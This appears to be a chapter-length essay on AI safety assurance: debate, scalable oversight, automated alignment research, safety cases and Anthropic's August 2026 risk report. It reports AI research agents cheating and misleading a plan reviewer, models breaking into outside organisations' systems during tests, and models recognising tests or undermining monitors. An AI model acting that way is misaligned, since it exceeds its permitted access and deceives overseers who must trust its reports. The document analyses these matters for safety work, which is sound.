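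- The agent does not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The agent's work can tolerate a few dishonest answers.

The claim that the agent has become good at debate depends on an exploration guarantee, meaning assurance that training has tried enough strategies to find the good ones. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so if a model never gives the honest answer to some kind of question, perhaps deliberately, rewarding honesty cannot teach it to. Nobody yet knows how to provide this assurance for a frontier model.

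To keep the agent honest during use, the company has to keep holding debates about the agent's real work and training the agent on the results. This training must correct any drift towards dishonesty before the agent has told enough lies to do serious damage.

An agent that is honest on average could still be unsafe. If it gives a million answers and one in 1,000 is dishonest, it tells 1,000 lies. Those lies might do little harm if they were scattered across hundreds of projects, but they could be disastrous if the agent put them all into the tests of its successor's safety. The argument therefore works best for jobs where no small group of answers matters very much, and safety research is unlikely to be one of them.

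Buhl and colleagues judge that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

The claim that good debaters are honest has a well-known problem. A dishonest debater could present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If the opponent has to challenge one step and picks at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Researchers call arguments like this obfuscated arguments.

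Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and another, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover must then choose a step whose probability it disputes and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that step until the question is simple enough for a person to judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises the work as finding conditions under which debates that break a problem into parts remain sound despite obfuscated arguments.

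The estimator no longer has to find the false step. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, so the whole argument has a probability of only about 37 per cent (0.999^1,000). The prover gains almost nothing by challenging a true step, because the estimate is only a tenth of a percentage point too low.

But an honest prover with 1,000 true steps would face the same problem. The method therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Adding independent evidence can make some honest arguments stable, but nobody knows whether this is possible for most of the questions that matter in AI safety.

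### How often weaker overseers succeed

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. Max Tegmark's estimate of the Compton constant is based on these experiments. The researchers rated models on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger model led by 400 points in general ability.

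| Game | Success rate for oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 52% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 14% |
| Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a planted flaw | 10% |
| Wargames | 9% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. A company could try to avoid large gaps by working in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate the best number of steps. Smaller steps are individually safer, but more of them are needed. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success and one failure makes the whole process fail, a five-step process succeeds only 59 per cent of the time.

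Debate did much better than the other games, which is some reason to use it. But a company would need far more than a 52 per cent chance of success before relying on oversight to prevent a catastrophe. The figures come from single contests in simple games. A real company could combine several checks on the same system, but that system might have more ways to deceive its overseer than the games allow.

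### Collections of narrow services

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI does not have to be a single agent. He described a large collection of services, each performing one kind of task. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services.

Each service would have limits on its task, budget and time. A service that designs a chip and then stops has little use for money or power after the chip is finished. Developers can also test it on the kinds of chips it will design, and have a separately built service check its work. People would decide what the services were for.

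Separate AI services are difficult to connect safely. Suppose a company uses different services to design a product, test it, buy its parts and sell it, and a manager approves each hand-over. If there are 200 hand-overs a day and each takes five minutes to check, the manager needs almost 17 hours. A rival that automates the approvals will be faster and cheaper. But its services together now pursue profit without supervision, much as a single agent would, and nobody has tested how they behave as a whole.

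AI companies also favour general systems because they are useful. A model trained on a very wide range of data can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so companies do not need a separate system for each. They can make a general model safer by limiting its tools and instructions to a narrow role, but it keeps its other abilities. TIME reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google are investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees that could do almost any job.

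Narrow services remain a good choice for narrow tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold. Governments would probably have to restrict general agents to make narrow services the main form of AI.

### Using AI to find the method

AI systems might find a safe method if people cannot find one in time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using research agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in when users try to get round a refusal.

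Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. For each of several tests, their result was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that they closed, and their score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, rather than the 40 per cent an ordinary average would give. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

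The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the failures did not disappear. In some runs on flattery, the agents closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

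The comparison favours the agents. Only they could try a method, see its score and improve it. Their result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably helped. And the volunteers may not have been as good, or as motivated, as the best researchers at AI companies. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

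In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This trial is closer to how companies would want to use the method, with each model helping to train a more capable successor, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

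The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the paper reports came from these 39 attempts. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers could count only the cheating their monitor detected.

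### Work that nobody can check

All ten failures already had tests, so the agents could measure their progress and people could check it. There are no such tests for the hardest parts of AI safety, like working out whether a new theory of how models form goals is right or whether a set of tests has missed a danger.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could fail even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to sabotage it. The research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This is worse than finding no solution, because a company that wrongly believes it has succeeded will go ahead when it could have stopped.

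Checking the work with more AI systems might not help much, because copies of the same model may share a blind spot. Errors can also build up when each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe, as they can in nested oversight.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They suggest training AI to predict which failures will appear in the next model, and quickly building new tests from the first few examples of a failure. Both would let agents safely do more kinds of work, but tests built from examples cannot prevent a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

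## Safety cases and layered safeguards

Tests, proofs and safer designs can each support part of a safety claim, but none is enough on its own for a frontier model. A developer making such a claim has to combine them, usually in a safety case, which sets out the argument step by step so that others can look for weak steps.

### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the paper's example means a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope describes the system, who may use it and how long the case remains valid. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, which are supported by evidence such as test results or expert judgement. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces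 them otherwise.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how the argument works for cyberattacks. A developer can split a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack a model might assist. A developer can also replace an untestable claim with a testable one, so that "the model cannot find flaws in a power grid's software" might become "the model fails these practice puzzles". Each move needs a further claim to justify it, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the puzzles resemble real hacking. The template also records "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence.

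Goemans and colleagues state their objective in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because a probability would suggest more precision than anyone has. With this wording, two reviewers could disagree about whether a model meets the objective. The 1 in 10 million figure is clear, but nobody can show that a frontier model meets it.

### An example for biological misuse

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a chatbot that, without safeguards, could help a novice make a biological weapon. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a company could argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. They leave the type of harm open, and the table adapts a shortened version of their argument to biology. The top claim is that over the next year the chatbot will add less than some threshold T to the expected number of deaths from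 biological attacks.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The only serious danger is that the chatbot helps novices with one type of weapon | Experts' study of possible attacks | The experts may have missed one |
| Evading the safeguards takes so long that few novices will persist | Trials by a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards | Real attackers may be more skilled or more determined |
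| The chatbot behaves in use as it does in tests | Comparison of test records with records of use | The model may recognise tests |
| The company will fix any new weakness within a month | Continued red-teaming and rewards for people who report weaknesses | Attackers may keep a weakness secret |
| The safeguards will stay in place all year | Company policy and computer security | Managers may relax them, or a thief may copy the model |

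To support the claim about novices, the company gives its red team a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get useful answers. Banning the testers' accounts would slow down the trial, so the company leaves them open and adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to evade the identity checks.

The company then converts the delay into a risk. In an invented example, a novice needs twelve months to make a weapon without the chatbot, three months with an unguarded version and nine months with the guarded one. Each year one novice would persist for twelve months, three for nine months and twenty for three months. If one in 100 of those who persist succeeds, the expected number of attacks a year is 0.01 without the chatbot, 0.2 with the unguarded version and 0.03 with the guarded one. The guarded chatbot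 adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. The red team can measure the delay, but the company has to rely largely on experts' guesses about how long novices would persist.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly when someone publishes a way around them. The company must therefore show that the risk would stay below the threshold during the month it needs to respond, even if the safeguards stopped working completely. This is easier to show if a weapon takes several months to make, although an attacker could save a month's worth of answers and keep working after the company responds.

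### Four kinds of argument

This example relies on safeguards, but a developer could make a different argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards.
- **Control:** the system could cause the harm, but the safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm despite the safeguards, but reliably will not.
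- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

For an inability argument, a red team works out how someone could cause the harm and chooses easier tasks that person would first need to be able to do. The developer trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. Training matters because a model might fail an ordinary test through lack of practice or on purpose.

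Inability arguments stop holding as developers make models more capable. A model that passes the easier tasks may not be dangerous, but its developer can no longer use those tasks to argue that it is harmless. By 2025, several developers could no longer rely on an inability argument for biological weapons. The argument can also fail after release, as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of such improvements and must write a new safety case once the improvements exceed that allowance.

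Control arguments last longer because they do not depend on the model's goals. The developer assumes that the model or its users will try as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe, and has a red team simulate this. But this works only while the red team is about as good at finding weaknesses as the users or the model. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers a model that might be able to undermine its monitors and deliberately do badly on tests. Its developer could no longer treat a poor test score as evidence that the model lacks the tested ability.

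A trustworthiness argument could in principle apply to a system of any ability, but it is hard to show that good behaviour will continue in untested situations and that the model is not just waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably require fundamental research advances. Deferring to AI advisers does not avoid the problem, because someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. In their 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

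The UK AI Security Institute's page *Safety Cases* lists four safety case templates, sketches and examples that it published between December 2024 and June 2025. They include Goemans and colleagues' inability template, a control argument and the argument from debate. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute warned readers not to expect high confidence from its 2024 sketches, which it wrote to find the gaps.

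### Combining confidence

All five claims in the table have to be true for the argument to work. If the company is 95 per cent sure of each and they are independent, it can be only about 77 per cent sure of all five (0.95⁵). If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. The table shortens the full argument, which has eleven claims at its lowest level. If those are independent and the company is 95 per cent sure of each, it can be only 57 per cent sure of all eleven. To be 99 per cent sure of all five claims in the table, if they are independent, the company would have to be 99.8 per cent sure of each.

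A 23 per cent chance that some claim is false means a 23 per cent chance that the argument does not support its conclusion. This is not the chance of an attack, since many mistakes would do no harm. The percentages themselves may also be misleading. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) knew of little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in safety arguments gives trustworthy results in practice. Advocates of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment.

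Separate safety cases for different dangers can also leave the total risk too high. If a company shows that the risks from biology, hacking and loss of control are each just below its limit, the total could be almost three times the limit.

### Safeguards that fail together

A chain of claims fails if any one claim fails, but an attack gets past a set of safeguards only if all of them miss it, so developers use several. Suppose a chatbot has been trained to refuse harmful requests, separate filters check the questions and the answers, and each of these three safeguards misses 1 harmful request in 100. If the misses are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past all three.

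But suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three, such as a disguise that none of them can detect. Then about 1 in 1,000 harmful requests (0.1 × 0.01) would get through because of that cause, while independent misses would add less than one in a million. The three safeguards together would therefore let through about a thousand times as many harmful requests as the simple multiplication suggests.

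| Share of misses with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Six safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If even 1 per cent of misses have a cause common to all the safeguards, going from three safeguards to six barely reduces the risk. Halving the number of these common-cause failures would nearly halve the risk.

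Safeguards that are AI models are likely to share causes of failure. In the 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, the company trains both the chatbot and its filters on newly discovered attacks, so an attack missing from that training data could defeat them all. Attackers also keep trying different requests until one gets through, so they are searching for the weaknesses that the safeguards share.

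If the danger comes from the model itself, every safeguard has to work against that same model. A model that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive another like it, and a monitor built from a copy of the model may share its mistakes. For instance, the monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident accepted the model's mistaken belief that its surroundings were simulated.

A company can reduce the problem by using safeguards that work in different ways. Clever wording may fool two language models, but it does not help someone pass an identity check or buy DNA from a supplier that screens its orders. The company can also test its safeguards together, as the red-team trial in the biological example mostly does, instead of testing each alone and multiplying the results. But by the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attack in a million gets through would take about three million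 independent attempts without a success.

### The record in other industries

Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to look for dangers the rules missed. Regulators in the nuclear, rail and petrochemical industries often require a safety case before they license a site or an operator.

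It is less clear how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence that they do. Such evidence is hard to collect because major accidents are rare and because an industry that adopts safety cases may change other practices at the same time.

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013) explains in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost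 more than £400,000, according to extracts from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230 (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Three organisations had taken part, but a shared assumption can mislead several reviewers, just as a common cause can disable several safeguards.

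In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". He criticised the military for routinely outsourcing safety cases, leaving out the people who operated the equipment and auditing only the process. His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on danger. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

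### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also co-ran the Knight and Leveson experiment, thinks the format encourages such mistakes. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Reviewers may then check the argument without noticing what it leaves out. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

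Supporters of safety cases partly agree. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to an engineering mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. One possible answer is that aviation reviewers can check their judgments against a long record of accidents and near misses, which reviewers of AI catastrophe risks would not have.

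Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that independent experts write a risk case against each AI system, so that regulators could hear both sides, as a court does. This addresses Leveson's criticism more directly than a change of name would, because it gives someone the job of looking for what the developer missed. Developers would have to give those experts enough access to find it.

### What AI safety cases leave out

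*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases but not enough of the method. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine, in contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. To address biological misuse, an AI developer could start by removing dangerous material from the training data, before it adds any filters.

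AI safety cases also tend to lack a systematic hazard analysis. Researchers often begin with catastrophes, such as a model that schemes against its developers, and it is unclear how they would treat the same fault if it caused less harm. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a hazard log that records each danger, what the company did about it and who accepted the remaining risk. They also found that none of the AI safety case research they listed had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves quickly.

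Feakins and colleagues take one of their examples from the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template includes the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The evidence given is that the developer will monitor for such attacks, revise its safety case and respond. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. This gap matters because a plan to respond to an attack does not show that the attack will not happen.

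They also recommend Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which would help with ordinary hazards but is hard to apply to extinction. They note that a standard risk assessment might treat the harm as infinite. In that case no precaution would be disproportionate, and a developer could never release anything. The developer would still need a limit on acceptable risk from somewhere else.

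The criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases is convincing, but better practice would not fill the gaps in the science. For example, a developer can record in a hazard log that nobody knows how to detect scheming, but would still need a way to detect it.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated companies' chances of making such a case in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025). He assumed that, within four years, a company would build AI that outperformed top human experts at almost all work done on a computer. In that scenario, he gave the leading companies less than a 20 per cent chance of showing convincingly, and in time, that their total existential risk was very low. He suggested a limit of 0.25 per cent over a company's lifetime, based partly on a comparison with ordinary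 death rates.

Greenblatt thinks such a case would need security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, and that no company is likely to achieve this in four years. A company would also have to rule out scheming. He gives about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will be good enough to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 per cent. The company would then need further evidence or safeguards strong enough to reduce the risk by another factor of about 13. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that control could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a tolerable cost. If these estimates are independent, this route has at most about a 9 per cent chance of success, before considering security.

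AI could speed up the research, but Greenblatt expects most of the help to come from systems dangerous enough to need a safety case. He also doubts that companies would stop if they could not produce one. A company that paused for long would lose its place among the leaders, and he thinks a more careful company should sometimes continue to reduce the danger from others. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* also quotes his concern that writing safety cases would put researchers in the habit of arguing that a model is safe. He prefers an open analysis of risk when development would go ahead anyway.

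His four-year forecast runs until early 2029, but the evidence by late 2026 mostly supports his doubts about the standard of assurance. OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration that year. Anthropic published assessments of its own risks, including a report in August. METR agreed in March that one model posed a "very low" risk of catastrophic sabotage, but that is a much narrower judgement than finding that all existential risk from a company is below 0.25 per cent. Anthropic also took months to discover that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and it would find it considerably harder to keep a determined government out of its own systems.

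## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its reviews

Anthropic has published unusually detailed arguments about the risks from its own models. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, concludes that the risk of catastrophe from those models is low. METR, which reviewed parts of this report and of earlier ones, has usually agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but has not always thought that Anthropic's argument supported the conclusion.

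### Scope and ratings

The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The two most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The company did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so a report limited to released models would have left it out.

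Anthropic considers three ways a catastrophe could happen. A misaligned model with wide access inside a powerful organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. AI could automate research and development (R&D) so quickly that power shifts suddenly within or between countries, or people lose control. Or someone could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

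Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but said the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. It also rated the risk from automated R&D "low", with less confidence than in February because models had become too capable for its best tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

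### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

The argument about misalignment is the most formal part of the report. Anthropic defines the total risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after safeguards have done their work, and splits it into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk.

Covered risk comes from unintentional misalignment that does harm through one of eight pathways Anthropic lists. For example, a model might do poor safety research on purpose, corrupt the training data of later models, run without authorisation, or undermine another AI developer or a government. Uncovered risk also comes from unintentional misalignment, but the harm occurs through a pathway that Anthropic has not listed. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI system introduced deliberately.

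Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind researchers have already seen. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = probability × harm × fraction not mitigated.

Harm here means the harm that would occur if nobody intervened. The last factor is the share of that harm that monitoring and other safeguards would not prevent. Most of the values come from eight claims.

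| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's wording | Where it enters the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Supports most of the other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Harm |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Probability |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | Probability and harm together |
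| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Fraction not mitigated |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Fraction not mitigated |
| 7 | The analysis covers the important threats | Sufficient | Uncovered risk |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Engineered risk |

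Anthropic doesn't need a claim about how likely known misalignment is, because researchers have already observed it. More importantly, none of the eight claims puts a limit on the harm that pervasive misalignment could do. Since Anthropic thinks safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent that harm, its argument about pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely.

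### The formula with invented numbers

The claims are in words and can't be multiplied directly, so the following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Harm is the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Fraction not mitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.5% | 20% | 40% | 0.04% |
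| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |

Covered risk is the sum of the last column, 0.08 per cent. If uncovered and engineered risk are 0.01 per cent each, the total is 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000.

Another reader could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. That change alone would raise the total to 0.46 per cent. Both readers could call the result "low" while disagreeing about whether it was acceptable.

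### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that the misaligned behaviour it has seen is concerning but not catastrophic, and that the models showed no aim beyond doing well at their tasks. But when the report came out, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. It published its analysis ten weeks later in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

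People can also disagree about what such incidents show. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, according to a list of complaints that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A model that breaks into real systems to finish a task is misaligned if its developers would reject that method, even if its goal is harmless.

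Anthropic gives four arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Researchers did not find it in earlier models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to notice.
- The training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 is unlikely to have produced it without any sign during training.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment would probably have revealed it.

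Anthropic says that the arguments from earlier models and from the assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments could still justify "very unlikely", but only if they are independent, and most of them rely on the same assumption that researchers would have noticed a misaligned model.

Another weakness of the argument from deliberately misaligned models is that misalignment that arises by accident might look different from misalignment that researchers try to produce. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026.

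Anthropic's arguments about context-dependent misalignment are similar but weaker, because researchers are less likely to come across behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The company adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that its current models are not capable enough to do so.

The claim that safeguards will probably work depends on a chain of events. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If, to use invented numbers again, monitors cover half of all attempts and catch 60 per cent of those, each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of detection. After five independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If staff fix nine in ten of the problems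 they find, the chance of preventing the harm is about 75 per cent.

That calculation works only if the model needs several attempts and the harm can be undone. Anthropic therefore argues separately that irreversible harm is also likely to be prevented. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" when customers use its models, but it expects less danger from their use than from its own.

Anthropic's arguments about uncovered and engineered risk are short. Anthropic tried to think of every important pathway and found eight. None of them quite describes a model that breaks into an unrelated organisation during a test, as Mythos 5 did. Those break-ins were not catastrophic, but if the list leaves out failures that have already happened, it could also leave out worse ones. Anthropic considers engineered risk low because it would be difficult to make a model dangerous deliberately without being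 noticed, and few people would want to. This argument is more convincing for a disgruntled employee than for a hostile government, which would have far more resources and might have a motive.

### What finding nothing proves

The most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that researchers rely on. If models lack this ability, researchers would probably have detected a misaligned model, so the absence of any findings of severe misalignment is evidence that there is none. That evidence is much weaker if models do have the ability.

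Let p be the probability of severe misalignment before anyone looks, and d the chance that researchers would detect it if it existed. Assuming no false alarms, the probability after they find nothing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 5 per cent. If researchers would detect misalignment 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.005/0.955, or about 0.5 per cent. If they would detect it only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.035/0.985, or about 3.6 per cent. If they could never detect it, the probability would stay at 5 per cent however long they looked.

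In the invented example, raising the probability of pervasive misalignment from 0.5 per cent to 3.6 per cent increases the total risk from 0.1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. A model that can hide misalignment from researchers can probably also hide it from monitors during use, so the fraction not mitigated should rise too. If it rises to 80 per cent for both kinds of unknown misalignment, the total risk is about 0.7 per cent, seven times the original figure. A single mistake about covert capabilities would therefore make several parts of the formula wrong.

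Common-cause failures limit what extra checks can add, as they do with safeguards. If a model passed four independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting misalignment, the probability that it is misaligned would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But if a misaligned model that can pass one check can pass them all, the probability would fall only to 3.6 per cent, the same as after one check.

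The main argument has changed since the previous report. According to METR (2026), the first general claim in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was that models trained by the company's usual methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) similarly began with what experience and training incentives suggested about a model's goals. The August report begins with what models are able to hide. This is an improvement, because abilities are usually easier to test than goals. But models gain abilities with each generation, so this argument, like others based on inability, will eventually fail.

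### How likely detection is

Misconduct can go unnoticed even when models lack covert capabilities, if nobody is looking in the right place. Anthropic's claim about those capabilities could therefore be true while the chance of detection is still low. The company's first search of its test records missed one incident, and in another, one of its monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight.

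In October, Anthropic described these weaknesses to investors in documents it filed with the American financial regulator for a planned sale of shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the documents state that the company's monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. They add that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such documents, but these risks bear directly on the value of d.

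Anthropic acknowledges four limitations in the report:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Each of the first three would mean that detection is less likely than Anthropic assumes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is little help if Claude is deceiving its overseers.

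Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but now welcomes them, because Anthropic discloses alarming information it could have withheld. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he still complains that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions.

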